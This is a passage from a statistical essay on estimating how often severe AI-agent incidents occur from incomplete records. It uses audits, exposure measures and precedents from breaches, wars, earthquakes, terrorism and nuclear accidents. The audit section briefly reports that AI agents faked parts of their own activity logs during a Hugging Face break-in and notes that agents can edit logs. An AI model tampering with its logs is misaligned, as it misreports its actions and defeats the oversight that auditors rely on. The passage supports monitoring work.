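α̂ = 1 + k / Σ ln(xᵢ₊₁/xᵢ).

Suppose the ten invented losses from the section on fitting occurred in this order: $1,200, $3,500, $1,050, $2,000, $10,000, $1,300, $1,700, $1,100, $2,500, $1,500. Five of the nine steps are increases, and the logarithms of their ratios add up to 4.41, so α̂ = 1 + 5/4.41 = 2.13. The ordinary formula gave 2.49 for the same losses. Ten incidents are too few for this difference to be meaningful, and a different order would give a different estimate. The method discards about half the data, so it needs a long record.

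The b-positive estimator would suit a company whose monitoring improves in steps. Suppose a monitor catches only losses above $100,000 in its first year and everything above $1,000 in its second. The combined record holds two years of large incidents and one year of small ones, so large incidents look about twice as common relative to small ones as they really are. The estimator avoids most of this error as long as the threshold seldom rises between one incident and the next.

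The estimator does not correct for a reporting probability r that rises gradually with size x. If r rises as x^β, each recorded incident comes from a power law with exponent α − β, and the ratios between successive incidents also give α − β. Like the ordinary formula, the estimator assumes that sizes are independent.

### Overlapping records and random audits

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can show how many each is missing. If list B was compiled independently of list A, the share of B's incidents that also appear on A estimates the share of all incidents that A contains. With n₁ incidents on A, n₂ on B and m on both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly.

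Here is an invented example with two ranges of size:

| Loss | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 300 | 200 | 20 | 3,000 |
| $10,000 or more | 100 | 100 | 40 | 250 |

The lists contain 640 different incidents, of which 160 cost $10,000 or more. That is one in four, which implies an α of 1.60. In the estimated totals, 250 of 3,250 incidents cost that much, or about one in 13, which implies an α of 2.11. The totals have to be estimated separately for each cost range. Applying the formula to all the incidents at once gives a total of only 2,000, because large incidents tend to be on both lists, and this overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

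Most public AI records are unsuitable for this because they are not independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on news, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Insurance claims or mandatory reports would make a better second list, although confidentiality may prevent anyone from matching them. They could also make the estimated total too large if confidential settlements keep insured losses out of the news, because that reduces the overlap.

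*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others contribute. With coverage this high, missing reports can't change the overall rate much, but they could still distort the slope if they were concentrated among large or small events.

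AI companies have an option that outsiders lack, which is to audit their own logs. Reviewers draw sessions at random, examine each one whether or not anything had flagged it, and check how many of the incidents they find were already in the company's record. Doing this separately for each range of sizes gives a direct estimate of r(x). The team can then weight each recorded incident by w = 1/r(x) and fit

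α̂ = 1 + Σwᵢ / Σ wᵢ ln(xᵢ/xmin).

In the first table, for example, each incident between $1,000 and $10,000 would count as about 23 on average.

Serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.4 of those runs on average. A better design samples more heavily where serious incidents are more likely, such as sessions with access to payment systems or the open internet, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Even so, an audit will measure r far better for small incidents than for large ones. For the largest incidents, the team needs a rule requiring it to investigate every case.

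An audit can find no missed disclosures even when some exist. Chincholikar and Chawla found no specific disclosure for 300 incidents. To check their search, they read the relevant filings in full for 40 of those incidents and found nothing they had missed. But with a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. That would be roughly 20 missed disclosures across the 300 incidents, almost three times the seven they had found.

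An audit also can't find incidents in logs outside the set it samples from. Anthropic's fourth incident was in a batch that the first search did not cover, so no random sample of the original 141,006 runs could have included it. Agents can sometimes alter the logs, too. Mission Local reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors need a second record that agents can't edit, such as network traffic stored on a separate system.

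## How changing deployment affects the slope, and whether a changing slope is a warning

Even a complete record of incidents can mislead if the systems behind them change. Within a year, an AI developer may release new models, give agents new permissions and sign up many more customers, so a single record can mix incidents from several processes. Some researchers see an opportunity in such changes, because if the slope flattens before a disaster, a team that keeps refitting it would have an early warning.

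### Three changes and what each does to the plot

The expected number of incidents of size x or more is the product of four factors:

N(x) = E · λ · (x/xmin)^−(α−1) · f(x/xc).

E is exposure, for example in agent-hours, and λ is the number of tail events per agent-hour. The third factor is the power law, and f lowers the count beyond the upper cutoff, xc.

More use raises E. If a company doubles its agent-hours and changes nothing else, incidents of every size become twice as common, so the line on the log-log plot moves up and its slope stays the same. A filter that blocks half of all incidents, whatever their size, halves λ and also doesn't change the slope.

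Changes in use or safeguards can change α. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018), a study of outages from 2002 to 2017, found lower exponents in the daytime and in summer, when the load on the grid is high, than at night and in winter. Large outages were therefore relatively more common under high load. For AI agents, slower containment would also lower α if harm grows until someone stops it.

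Greater capability, or more connections between systems, can raise the cutoff xc. An agent with access to one customer's database can destroy only that database, while an agent with a master password can destroy all of them. The small incidents may look the same in both cases.

A fitted slope can't show that the cutoff has risen. Suppose α is 2, and a new release raises the cutoff from a thousand times the threshold to a million times. The average loss per tail event doubles, from about 7 times the threshold to 14. But only one tail event in a thousand exceeds the old cutoff, so a record of 100 tail events has a 90% chance of containing none that do. A team monitoring the slope would get much the same fit as before and conclude that nothing had changed.

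Perrier analyses an extreme version of this problem in a theoretical model, without data. Losses are zero until some property of the system, such as its computing resources, passes a critical value, and then they jump. Records from before the jump therefore contain no information about the losses after it. A team has to estimate the cutoff from other evidence, such as which systems its agents can reach and how many customers depend on the same model.

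### Dividing by exposure

A team can separate more use from more danger by dividing the number of tail events by exposure. If it recorded 40 tail events in a year with 1 million agent-hours and 90 in the next year with 3 million, the count more than doubled, but the rate fell from 40 to 30 per million agent-hours. With so few events, the 95% interval for the ratio of the second year's rate to the first's runs from 0.52 to 1.09, so the true rate may not have fallen.

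The result also depends on the measure of exposure. If the agents used ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the second year, incidents per token fell by 78%. If they completed only 1.5 times as many tasks, incidents per task rose by 50%.

| Measure of exposure | What it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Harm that can start at any moment | Faster agents do more in an hour |
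| Runs or sessions | Failures that depend on how a task begins | One run may last a minute or a week |
| Actions, such as commands and payments | Mistakes in individual steps | Reading a file counts the same as deleting one |
| Tokens | Comparisons based on billing records | Longer reasoning adds tokens without adding access |
| Completed tasks | Risk relative to benefit | Tasks grow harder as agents improve |

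Developers can extract most of these from their own logs, but outsiders have little data. No public source reports agent-hours the way California publishes autonomous miles, and the usage index that Trout and colleagues used combines very different products. Companies occasionally publish a usable figure, such as Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, a rate of about 2 per 100,000 (95% interval 0.4 to 6).

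Every choice of divisor assumes something about how incidents arise. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives the example of dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries. Pairs grow roughly as the square of the number of countries, so war appears to decline as the number of countries rises, even if the number of wars per year stays the same. Dividing incidents by pairs of agents would have the same effect. When a network grows from 100 agents to 1,000, the number of pairs grows about a hundredfold, but most of those pairs may never interact.

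Dividing the whole record by one exposure figure doesn't change its slope. If agents that can only read files and agents that can make payments have different slopes, the team needs exposure and incident counts for each group.

### Pooling two periods

Suppose a company's incidents had an exponent of 3 before a new release and 2 after it, with 1,000 tail events in each period. An analyst who doesn't know about the change fits one power law to all 2,000 events. The average of ln(size/threshold) is 0.5 in the first period and 1 in the second, so the pooled average is 0.75 and the fitted exponent is α̂ = 1 + 1/0.75 ≈ 2.33.

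| Size relative to the threshold | Expected before release (α = 3) | Expected after release (α = 2) | Both periods | Pooled fit (α = 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times or more | 10 | 100 | 110 | 93 |
| 100 times or more | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times or more | 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The pooled exponent describes neither period. The second period accounts for 91% of the incidents at least ten times the threshold and 99% of those at least a hundred times the threshold. If the next period resembles the second, the team should expect one incident at least a thousand times the threshold. The pooled fit predicts 0.1 per period, a tenth as many.

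Raising the threshold tenfold reveals part of the problem, because the pooled exponent falls to 2.05 when few of the earlier incidents are large enough to be included. A goodness-of-fit test is less useful in small records, because the pooled fit differs from the true combined curve by at most 2.7 percentage points, about half the gap that chance typically produces with 100 events per period. It is safer to record the model version and permissions for every incident and to fit each period separately before combining any.

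### How many events it takes to notice a change

Splitting the record leaves fewer events for each fit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from α₁ to α₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs about

n = 7.84 · [(α₁ − 1)² + (α₂ − 1)²] / (α₁ − α₂)²

tail events. The formula follows from the standard error of α, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power.

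| Change in α | Tail events needed in each period | How much more common incidents of 1,000 times the threshold become, relative to all tail events |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 2.0 | 40 | 1,000 times |
| 2.5 to 2.0 | 100 | 32 times |
| 2.5 to 2.2 | 320 | 8 times |
| 2.5 to 2.4 | 3,300 | 2 times |

If the slope falls from 2.5 to 2.2, very large incidents become eight times as common, but a team with 50 tail events in each period would miss the change about four times in five. A company with 100 tail events a year would need more than six years to collect 320 events before the change and 320 after it. By then it would probably have replaced its models several times, and each replacement could have changed the slope again.

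These figures assume that incidents are independent, so a record with many losses from the same fault needs more incidents. A change in the rate of tail events is much easier to detect than a change in the slope. If the rate doubles, from about 25 tail events in one period to about 50 in the next period of equal length, there is an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### Data breaches

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested whether data breaches were becoming larger and more frequent, as reports claimed. They used a public list of US breaches kept by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which contained 4,571 breaches from 2005 to September 2015. Of these, 2,253 had an estimated number of exposed records.

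They separated negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, from malicious ones, such as hacks. For each group, they compared models in which the typical breach size could change over time with one in which it stayed constant, and the constant model did better for both. They also found no trend in how often breaches occurred, or in the size or frequency of breaches of at least 500,000 records.

Heavy tails can easily produce an apparent trend. The security company Symantec reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013. Part of that rise came from a breach first reported as 200 million records and later revised to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, increases that large appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

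But their test could also have missed a real trend, because breach sizes vary so widely. If the typical malicious breach had doubled in size over the period, the test would have missed the increase about four times in five. At that growth rate, around 7% a year, they would have needed about 17 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting it. The main models also assumed that the spread of sizes was constant, so they were poorly suited to detecting a tail that grew heavier while the median stayed the same. The separate test of large breaches only partly addressed this weakness, since it used just 93 malicious and 121 negligent cases.

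*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) did find a change. It examined only large breaches and estimated that the exponent was falling by 0.027 a year (p = 0.04). Over ten years, that would make breaches of a thousand times the threshold about 6.5 times more common relative to those just above it. The study also found that the maximum possible breach size was rising.

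Pooling different kinds of breach may explain part of the disagreement. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that hacks were growing larger while other kinds of breach were roughly stable. The malicious group in the 2016 study combined 469 hacks with 312 cases of insider theft and card fraud, which could have diluted a trend in the hacks.

The largest breach in the 2016 study exposed 130 million records. By the time of the 2019 study, breaches of more than a billion records had occurred. The two studies used different data, so this doesn't prove that the cutoff rose, but a limit based on the earlier data would have been far too low.

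### Interstate wars

Researchers who study war face the same problem with fewer events and a much longer record. Clauset's 2019 chapter presents results, first published in 2018, on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measuring each war's size in battle deaths. A power law with α = 1.53 ± 0.07 fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths well (p = 0.78).

Clauset tested whether war had changed after 1945. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset then simulated many histories by keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the full record, so that the distribution of sizes never changed. In 62% of these histories, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

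If large wars continue at the postwar rate, it will take about another 100 years to distinguish the long peace from luck at the usual 5% level. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset concludes only that any change in war was probably not dramatic. A decline in one region could also have offset a rise in another. Opposite trends could cancel out in a record of AI incidents too if, for example, coding agents became safer while agents with access to payments became more dangerous.

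Other analyses reached different conclusions. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) argue for dividing battle deaths by world population, because that measures a random person's risk of dying in war. Clauset objects that this assumes wars grow in proportion to population, and that it almost always makes violence appear to decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that found possible changes around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. Researchers who try many dates are more likely to find an apparent change by chance, so they need stronger evidence than researchers who choose one date in advance.

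### The Texas power grid

Salvaña and Tangonan (2025), in *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality*, make the boldest claim that a changing slope can serve as a warning. They report that the exponent for outage sizes fell from 1.45 in 2018 to 0.95 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2021, and that this would have given 6 to 12 months' warning of the February 2021 power crisis in Texas, which killed more than 200 people and cost about $130 billion during a winter storm.

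They set their warning line at an exponent of 1, stating that the average outage is finite above that value and infinite below it. But that limit applies to the exceedance exponent, α − 1. They define α from the density, so the limit should be 2. All the exponents they found lie between about 0.6 and 1.6, so the correct limit would have put Texas below the warning line in all nine years, including the calm period of 2017–2018.

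The fitting method is also unreliable. For each 180-day window, it counts how often each exact outage size occurred and fits a straight line to the logarithms. Most large sizes occur only once, which creates the same flat row of points that biases fits to narrow histograms. In a window with more large outages, more sizes would occur only once, so the line would flatten further even if the underlying exponent were the same.

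The paper doesn't report the error on any exponent or the number of events in any window. The data are readings taken every 15 minutes for each county. The paper's analysis of extreme events used only the largest outage each day, but it is unclear whether the exponents are based on the same selection. If they are, each window holds at most 180 outages. If they are based on every reading, a window could hold up to 4.4 million readings, and a ten-hour outage could be counted 40 times.

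It is also unclear whether the fit that gave 0.62 included outages from the crisis itself. According to the abstract, the drop coincided with the crisis, but the results section places it immediately before. Each window covers the previous 180 days, so any window ending after the crisis began would include some of the largest outages in the record. The low exponent would then be partly a result of the crisis rather than a warning of it. A fit to a window ending on 31 January 2021 would show whether the exponent was already low before the crisis.

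The earlier fall below 1, in mid-2020, can't have this problem. But the exponent also fell below 1 several other times between 2014 and 2022, and the study doesn't count how many of those falls would have been false alarms. A new estimate every 30 days gave about 100 chances to find a low value, with only one catastrophe to match. The seasons may also have changed the exponent, since a 180-day window can cover mostly summer or mostly winter. The study shows that its estimates varied widely, but not that anyone could have used them to predict the crisis.

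### Earthquake slopes as warnings

Seismologists have tested a similar idea with better data. After a large earthquake, a larger one follows about 5% of the time. Gulia and Wiemer (2019), in *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks*, proposed that the slope of the size distribution of the smaller quakes that follow a large one could help predict whether a larger one is coming.

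Their slope is the b-value in the formula log N = a − bM, where N is the number of quakes of magnitude M or more. Each step in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so the exponent for energy is α = 1 + b/1.5, and a b-value of 1 corresponds to α = 1.67. Laboratory and field studies have linked lower b-values to higher stress in rock, so the proposal has a physical basis that the Texas study lacks.

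After a quake of magnitude 6 or more, the method compares the b-value near the fault with its earlier level. A rise of at least 10% gives a green light, meaning the largest quake has probably passed. A fall of at least 10% gives a red light, and anything in between gives a yellow one. Of 58 past sequences, 29 had enough data to classify.

| Signal | Sequences | Followed by a larger quake |
|---|---|---|
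| Green | 18 | 0 |
| Yellow | 8 | 0 |
| Red | 3 | 2 |

Gulia and Wiemer report an accuracy of 95%, or 20 correct out of the 21 sequences rated green or red. But a forecaster who always predicted no larger quake would have been right in 27 of the 29 cases, or 93%. The evidence that red lights are useful comes from only two successes, Amatrice in Italy and Kumamoto in Japan, both in 2016. Gulia and Wiemer had used these sequences to develop the hypothesis, so neither was an independent test. They acknowledge that they need more cases and tests on future earthquakes.

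Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020), in *Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)*, tested the method on two new sequences. The first was at Ridgecrest, California, where a magnitude 6.4 quake in July 2019 preceded a magnitude 7.1 quake. The method leaves several choices to experts, such as which fault to analyse and how much early data to discard, so they tried 1,000 reasonable combinations. Only 7.4% correctly identified both the foreshocks and the aftershocks, while 76.7% gave neutral results.

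In Puerto Rico, a magnitude 6.4 quake struck in January 2020, and the b-value then fell further instead of rising. Five weeks later the warning light was still red. Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues noted that this would count as a failure unless a larger quake followed. They also pointed out that a low b-value is partly self-fulfilling as a warning, because it means large quakes already make up a greater share of the sequence, so another should be no surprise. A shallow slope in outage or AI incident data is partly self-fulfilling in the same way.

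In *Comment on "Two foreshock sequences post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)"*, Gulia and Wiemer objected that the test had departed from their method in six ways. The critics accepted two of these and disputed the other four. Gulia and Wiemer's (2020) own analysis of Ridgecrest found that the b-value fell by 23% after the first quake and rose to 26% above its earlier level after the second. This gave a red light and then a green one, as the method predicts, so two expert teams got different results for the same earthquakes.

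The result also depends on the area chosen. Kumamoto was one of the two original successes, but *Changes in seismicity pattern due to the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake sequence* (2021) found that the northern part of the area gave a green light before the larger quake. The method's developers have since automated it with the b-positive estimator, which removes several expert choices, and report that six more sequences fit the hypothesis. Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci still called for further tests, ideally on future earthquakes, before anyone used the original method in official forecasting.

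The 2026 review *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* warns against treating a change in b-value as direct evidence that stress is rising or a large quake is coming. It advises researchers to check first that the change is statistically significant. Using more quakes makes each estimate steadier but can average away the brief change that was supposed to be the warning.

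An AI team would face this trade-off with far less data. A 10% change in the b-value corresponds to a 10% change in α − 1, such as a fall in α from 2.5 to 2.35. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power takes about 1,400 tail events in each period. Seismologists can attempt this because a large earthquake produces thousands of smaller ones within hours or days. An AI company would probably see that many serious incidents in a short time only during a major failure, when the count alone would be enough reason to act.

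## From a slope to the expected frequency of destructive failures

A team with a complete record from a stable period and a well-fitted slope still has to convert the slope into an expected frequency, such as "once in 50 years".

### The conversion and its error

As before, the yearly rate of incidents of size X or more is the rate of tail events, λ, times the share of them that are that large:

events per year = λ · (X/xmin)^−(α−1).

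If events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−events per year × T).

Suppose a team recorded 50 tail events in one year and fitted α̂ = 2.5. Under that fit, one tail event in 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600, is at least a thousand times the threshold size. The team should expect 0.0016 incidents of that size a year, or one in about 630 years. The chance of at least one within ten years is 1.6%.

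With 50 tail events, the 95% interval for α runs from 2.08 to 2.92. At the low end, an incident of the same size occurs about once in 36 years, and at the high end about once in 11,000. The chance of at least one in ten years falls from 24% to less than 0.1%. Uncertainty in the count of 50 matters much less, because on its own it moves the estimate only between about 480 and 850 years.

The figure of 630 years also understates the risk implied by the interval. The rate depends exponentially on α, so if the true slope is shallower than the estimate, the expected number of incidents rises by more than it would fall if the slope were steeper by the same amount. Averaged over the plausible slopes, the expected rate is about three times as high, or one incident in roughly 220 years. A team that sets money aside for expected losses should use this average rate.

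Very little of this estimate comes from direct observation. A year without an incident of that size shows only, with 95% confidence, that such incidents occur less than three times a year on average. Even the pessimistic end of the interval, once in 36 years, is about a hundred times lower, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the line continues.

### The same record with other curves

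Other curves can fit the same 50 events and imply very different frequencies of destructive failures. The table compares the power law with three alternatives. One is a power law with an upper cutoff, which falls off exponentially beyond about 1,000 times the threshold. The other two are lognormals, chosen so that fitting a power law to their tail events would again give an α̂ of about 2.5. The 50 tail events are the largest 1% of 5,000 incidents in one lognormal and the largest 10% of 500 in the other.

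| Curve | Average wait for 10 times the threshold | For 100 times | For 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 8 months | 20 years | 630 years |
| Power law with upper cutoff | 8 months | 25 years | 3,300 years |
| Lognormal, top hundredth | 10 months | 130 years | 76,000 years |
| Lognormal, top tenth | 14 months | 750 years | 6.5 million years |

At ten times the threshold, the four curves predict between 0.9 and 1.6 incidents a year, which is too close to distinguish with one year of data. At a thousand times the threshold, the longest predicted wait for an incident is about 10,000 times the shortest. The 95% interval of 36 to 11,000 years excludes both lognormal predictions because it accounts only for error in the slope and assumes that sizes follow a power law.

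### The most careful precedent: terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tried to account for both kinds of uncertainty. They estimated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill at least as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people according to their source. Of the 13,274 deadly attacks in their database, the second-largest, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

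Their simplest calculation uses the conversion formula directly. In the database, 994 attacks killed ten or more people, and the exponent above that threshold was 2.4. The expected number of attacks with at least 2,749 deaths is therefore 994 × 274.9^−1.4 = 0.38 over the 40 years, which gives a 32% chance of at least one. When they started the same power law at one death instead of ten, the chance fell to 18%, because that version predicts that 4% of attacks kill ten or more people, while 7.5% actually did.

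For the main estimates, they removed the 2001 attack from the data and resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times. They fitted a curve to each resample, calculated the chance of an attack that large, and averaged the results. They did this for the power law, the lognormal and the stretched exponential (another name for the Weibull). Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three.

| Curve for the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
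|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold refitted each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that the 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier, since every curve gave it a reasonable chance. They chose not to average the curves, because an average can look more precise than it is. The table supports this choice, since the intervals for the lognormal and for the power law with a fixed threshold don't overlap. Neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about which curve to use.

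The extrapolation was also much shorter than an AI team would need, because the target was only 5.5 times the size of the largest attack left in the data. Yet a second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

The journal printed six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted the more flexible generalized Pareto curve. It gave the 2001 attack a probability of 9% with a threshold of ten deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50, and practically zero with a threshold of 100. They compared the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the data and tropical storms produce the extremes. "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?"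 they asked, referring to the attacks above their lowest threshold.

Their near-zero figure rests on only 33 attacks, and the interval for the shape of the curve includes both a fixed maximum and a heavy tail. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law estimates changed far less with the threshold. But some of that stability arises because a power law cannot bend to follow the data, so it gives similar estimates even where it fits poorly.

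Mohler (2013) found such a bend among attacks with explosives, the weapon type with the highest estimated probability. The single power law fitted the middle of the tail well but the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. Fitting a line with a break at 80 deaths lowered the estimated probability from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the break was modest (p = 0.07), and Mohler had chosen its position by eye. But the same kind of misfit can occur in other datasets, because far out in the tail the fitted and observed cumulative curves are both so close to zero that even a serious misfit barely affects the KS distance used to choose the threshold.

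Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the 90% intervals on artificial data for which the true probability was known. In four of six set-ups, the intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time or slightly more often. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. One failure came from treating the threshold as known, and the other from data that followed a power law only approximately.

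Other critics doubted that a single process had produced 40 years of attacks. Gill (2013) pointed to the decline of home-grown terrorism in western Europe and its rise elsewhere. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a curve with an exponential cutoff, which might make the 2001 attack an outlier after all, and noted that people who hear a forecast can act on it and change the outcome. Gentry White (2013) used assassinations of US presidents to show how forecasts based on past events can fail. In 1864, a forecaster using the record to date would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have been five for the twentieth century, which had one.

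In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law as the only candidate with published mechanisms, and argued that simple curves are less likely to overfit a few large events. They also conceded that there is no clear statistical way to reconcile curves that give different results.

They had made forecasts for 2012–2021 too, under three assumptions about how common terrorism would be:

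| Deadly attacks per year | Lognormal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

Mohler pointed out that the number of attacks changed the estimate more than the choice of curve did. The number of incidents would matter even more for AI agents, because their use can multiply within a year. No attack that large occurred in those ten years. In the middle scenario, the lognormal gave that outcome an 81% chance and the power law 54%, so a decade without such an attack barely helps to decide between them.

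### Accidents that leave the line

Reich and Porter suspected that the largest events come from a different process than the smaller ones. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial and natural risks, calls such events "dragon kings". Some mechanism amplifies them beyond the size expected from the line through the smaller events. If AI failures include dragon kings, even a correctly fitted slope will underestimate the worst failures.

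The best-known case is nuclear power. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. For accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, the exponent α was about 1.55 (they quote the exceedance form, 0.55). Because α is well below 2, the average loss depends heavily on the upper cutoff. If the largest possible loss equals Fukushima's, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If it is ten times larger, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year.

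Their evidence for dragon kings comes mainly from radiation rather than cost. They measured releases on a logarithmic scale where each step means ten times more radiation. Of the fifteen accidents above 3.5 on this scale, eleven were below 5 and followed a power law, while the other four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) were between 7 and 8. The fitted line predicts about one accident above 7. A curve with a separate cluster for the largest accidents fitted significantly better than the plain power law (p = 0.04). For costs, the corresponding test gave p-values of about 0.1, and the largest accidents still fell roughly on a straight line in the plot.

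Fifteen accidents are very few to support such a claim, and the p-value overstates the evidence because the cluster was visible on the plot before anyone tested for it. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied further tests and again concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but noted that the shape of the data weakens the tests. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, reported the same pattern in a larger database of accident precursors, but that result is not fully independent because it comes partly from the group's own risk models.

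The result also depends on which accidents are counted. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) built a larger database and described an earlier one by Sovacool as much lower in quality. They argued that counting accidents at weapons facilities alongside those at commercial power stations is misleading. Kyshtym was a waste explosion at a Soviet weapons site, so excluding weapons facilities would reduce the cluster of four to three.

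An independent test on other disasters gave a different result. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, examined insured catastrophe losses in the United States from 1990 to 2004. An earlier curve, fitted to all losses in the 1990s, had made Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake look like outliers. When they fitted a power law only to the tail, neither event was an outlier, and nor was the attack of 11 September 2001. They concluded that "dragon kings are a model dependent feature". Whether an event is an outlier depends on the curve it is compared with, and a badly fitted curve produces false outliers.

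For nuclear power, the label makes only a modest difference to the forecast. At the higher of the two accident rates in the 2015 study, about 1.2 accidents costing $20 million or more occur worldwide each year. A plain power law with α = 1.55 then predicts an accident as costly as Fukushima (about $170 billion) once in 125 years. With a heavier tail for the largest accidents, the study predicts one in 75 years. Across the models in the published version (2017), the chance of such an accident reaches 50% after 60 to 150 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), by the same three researchers, puts the standard error of such figures at about 50%.

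Major nuclear accidents have happened often enough to allow a rough check of their expected frequency without a fitted slope. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) counted accidents and found a 14% chance of one at the top level of the international scale in a random five-year period. That is about one in 33 years, close to the 40 years that Wheatley and colleagues calculated for damage on the scale of Chernobyl. But the count depends on whether accidents at the same site are treated as independent, which Rose and Sweeting question in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. Three reactors at Fukushima suffered core damage, so commercial nuclear power has had either three such accidents or five, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one or three.

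The nuclear record also shows that a curve fitted too early can underestimate the chance of extreme accidents. Before 1980, accident costs followed an exponential distribution above the threshold, with a median of $283 million. Under that distribution, an accident on the scale of Fukushima would have practically no chance of occurring. After 1980, the median fell to $77 million, but the tail became far heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. Better reporting of small accidents could also explain the lower median, but not the later disasters.

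### Failures with no precedent

A dragon king at least appears in the record once it has happened. A new kind of AI failure appears nowhere until its first occurrence, because the record can contain only the failures that past systems were able to produce. An agent that cannot delete backups leaves no small backup deletions from which to estimate large ones. When a new release can delete them, the rate of very large losses becomes

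rate from the old line + rate of the new failure,

and the old incidents determine only the first term.

Experience lowers the upper limit on the second term, the rate of new kinds of failure, very slowly. After three years without such a failure, the rate could still be as high as one a year. A team would have to wait about 1,900 years without one to establish from experience alone that such failures are rarer than the fitted line's rate of one in 630 years. More incidents of the old kind would reduce the error in the first term but would not change the second.

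In Perrier's model, losses jump once some property of the system passes a threshold, so the chance of a large loss depends on how often the property comes near that threshold. This suggests measuring the property instead of the losses, but Perrier doesn't specify which property to measure or where its threshold lies. The model also doesn't determine the shape of the loss distribution's tail. Its main theorem assumes that larger losses require a smaller overshoot of the threshold, while in its power-law example the overshoot grows with the loss.

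Engineers usually list the ways a system could fail and assign each a probability instead. Unlike a fitted slope, such a list can include failures that have never happened, but only if someone thinks of them. The nuclear industry does this for every plant, yet according to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, the plants' own analyses had missed 30% of the significant accident precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

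### Heinrich's triangle

Workplace safety managers have relied on a cruder form of the same inference since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar ones cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and found ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

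Heinrich's triangle is a line through two or three points, with no units on the size axis. Its numbers imply an α of about 2.5 if a major injury is ten times as bad as a minor one, but about 1.7 if it is a hundred times as bad. The triangle therefore can't be used to estimate how often a disaster will kill hundreds of people.

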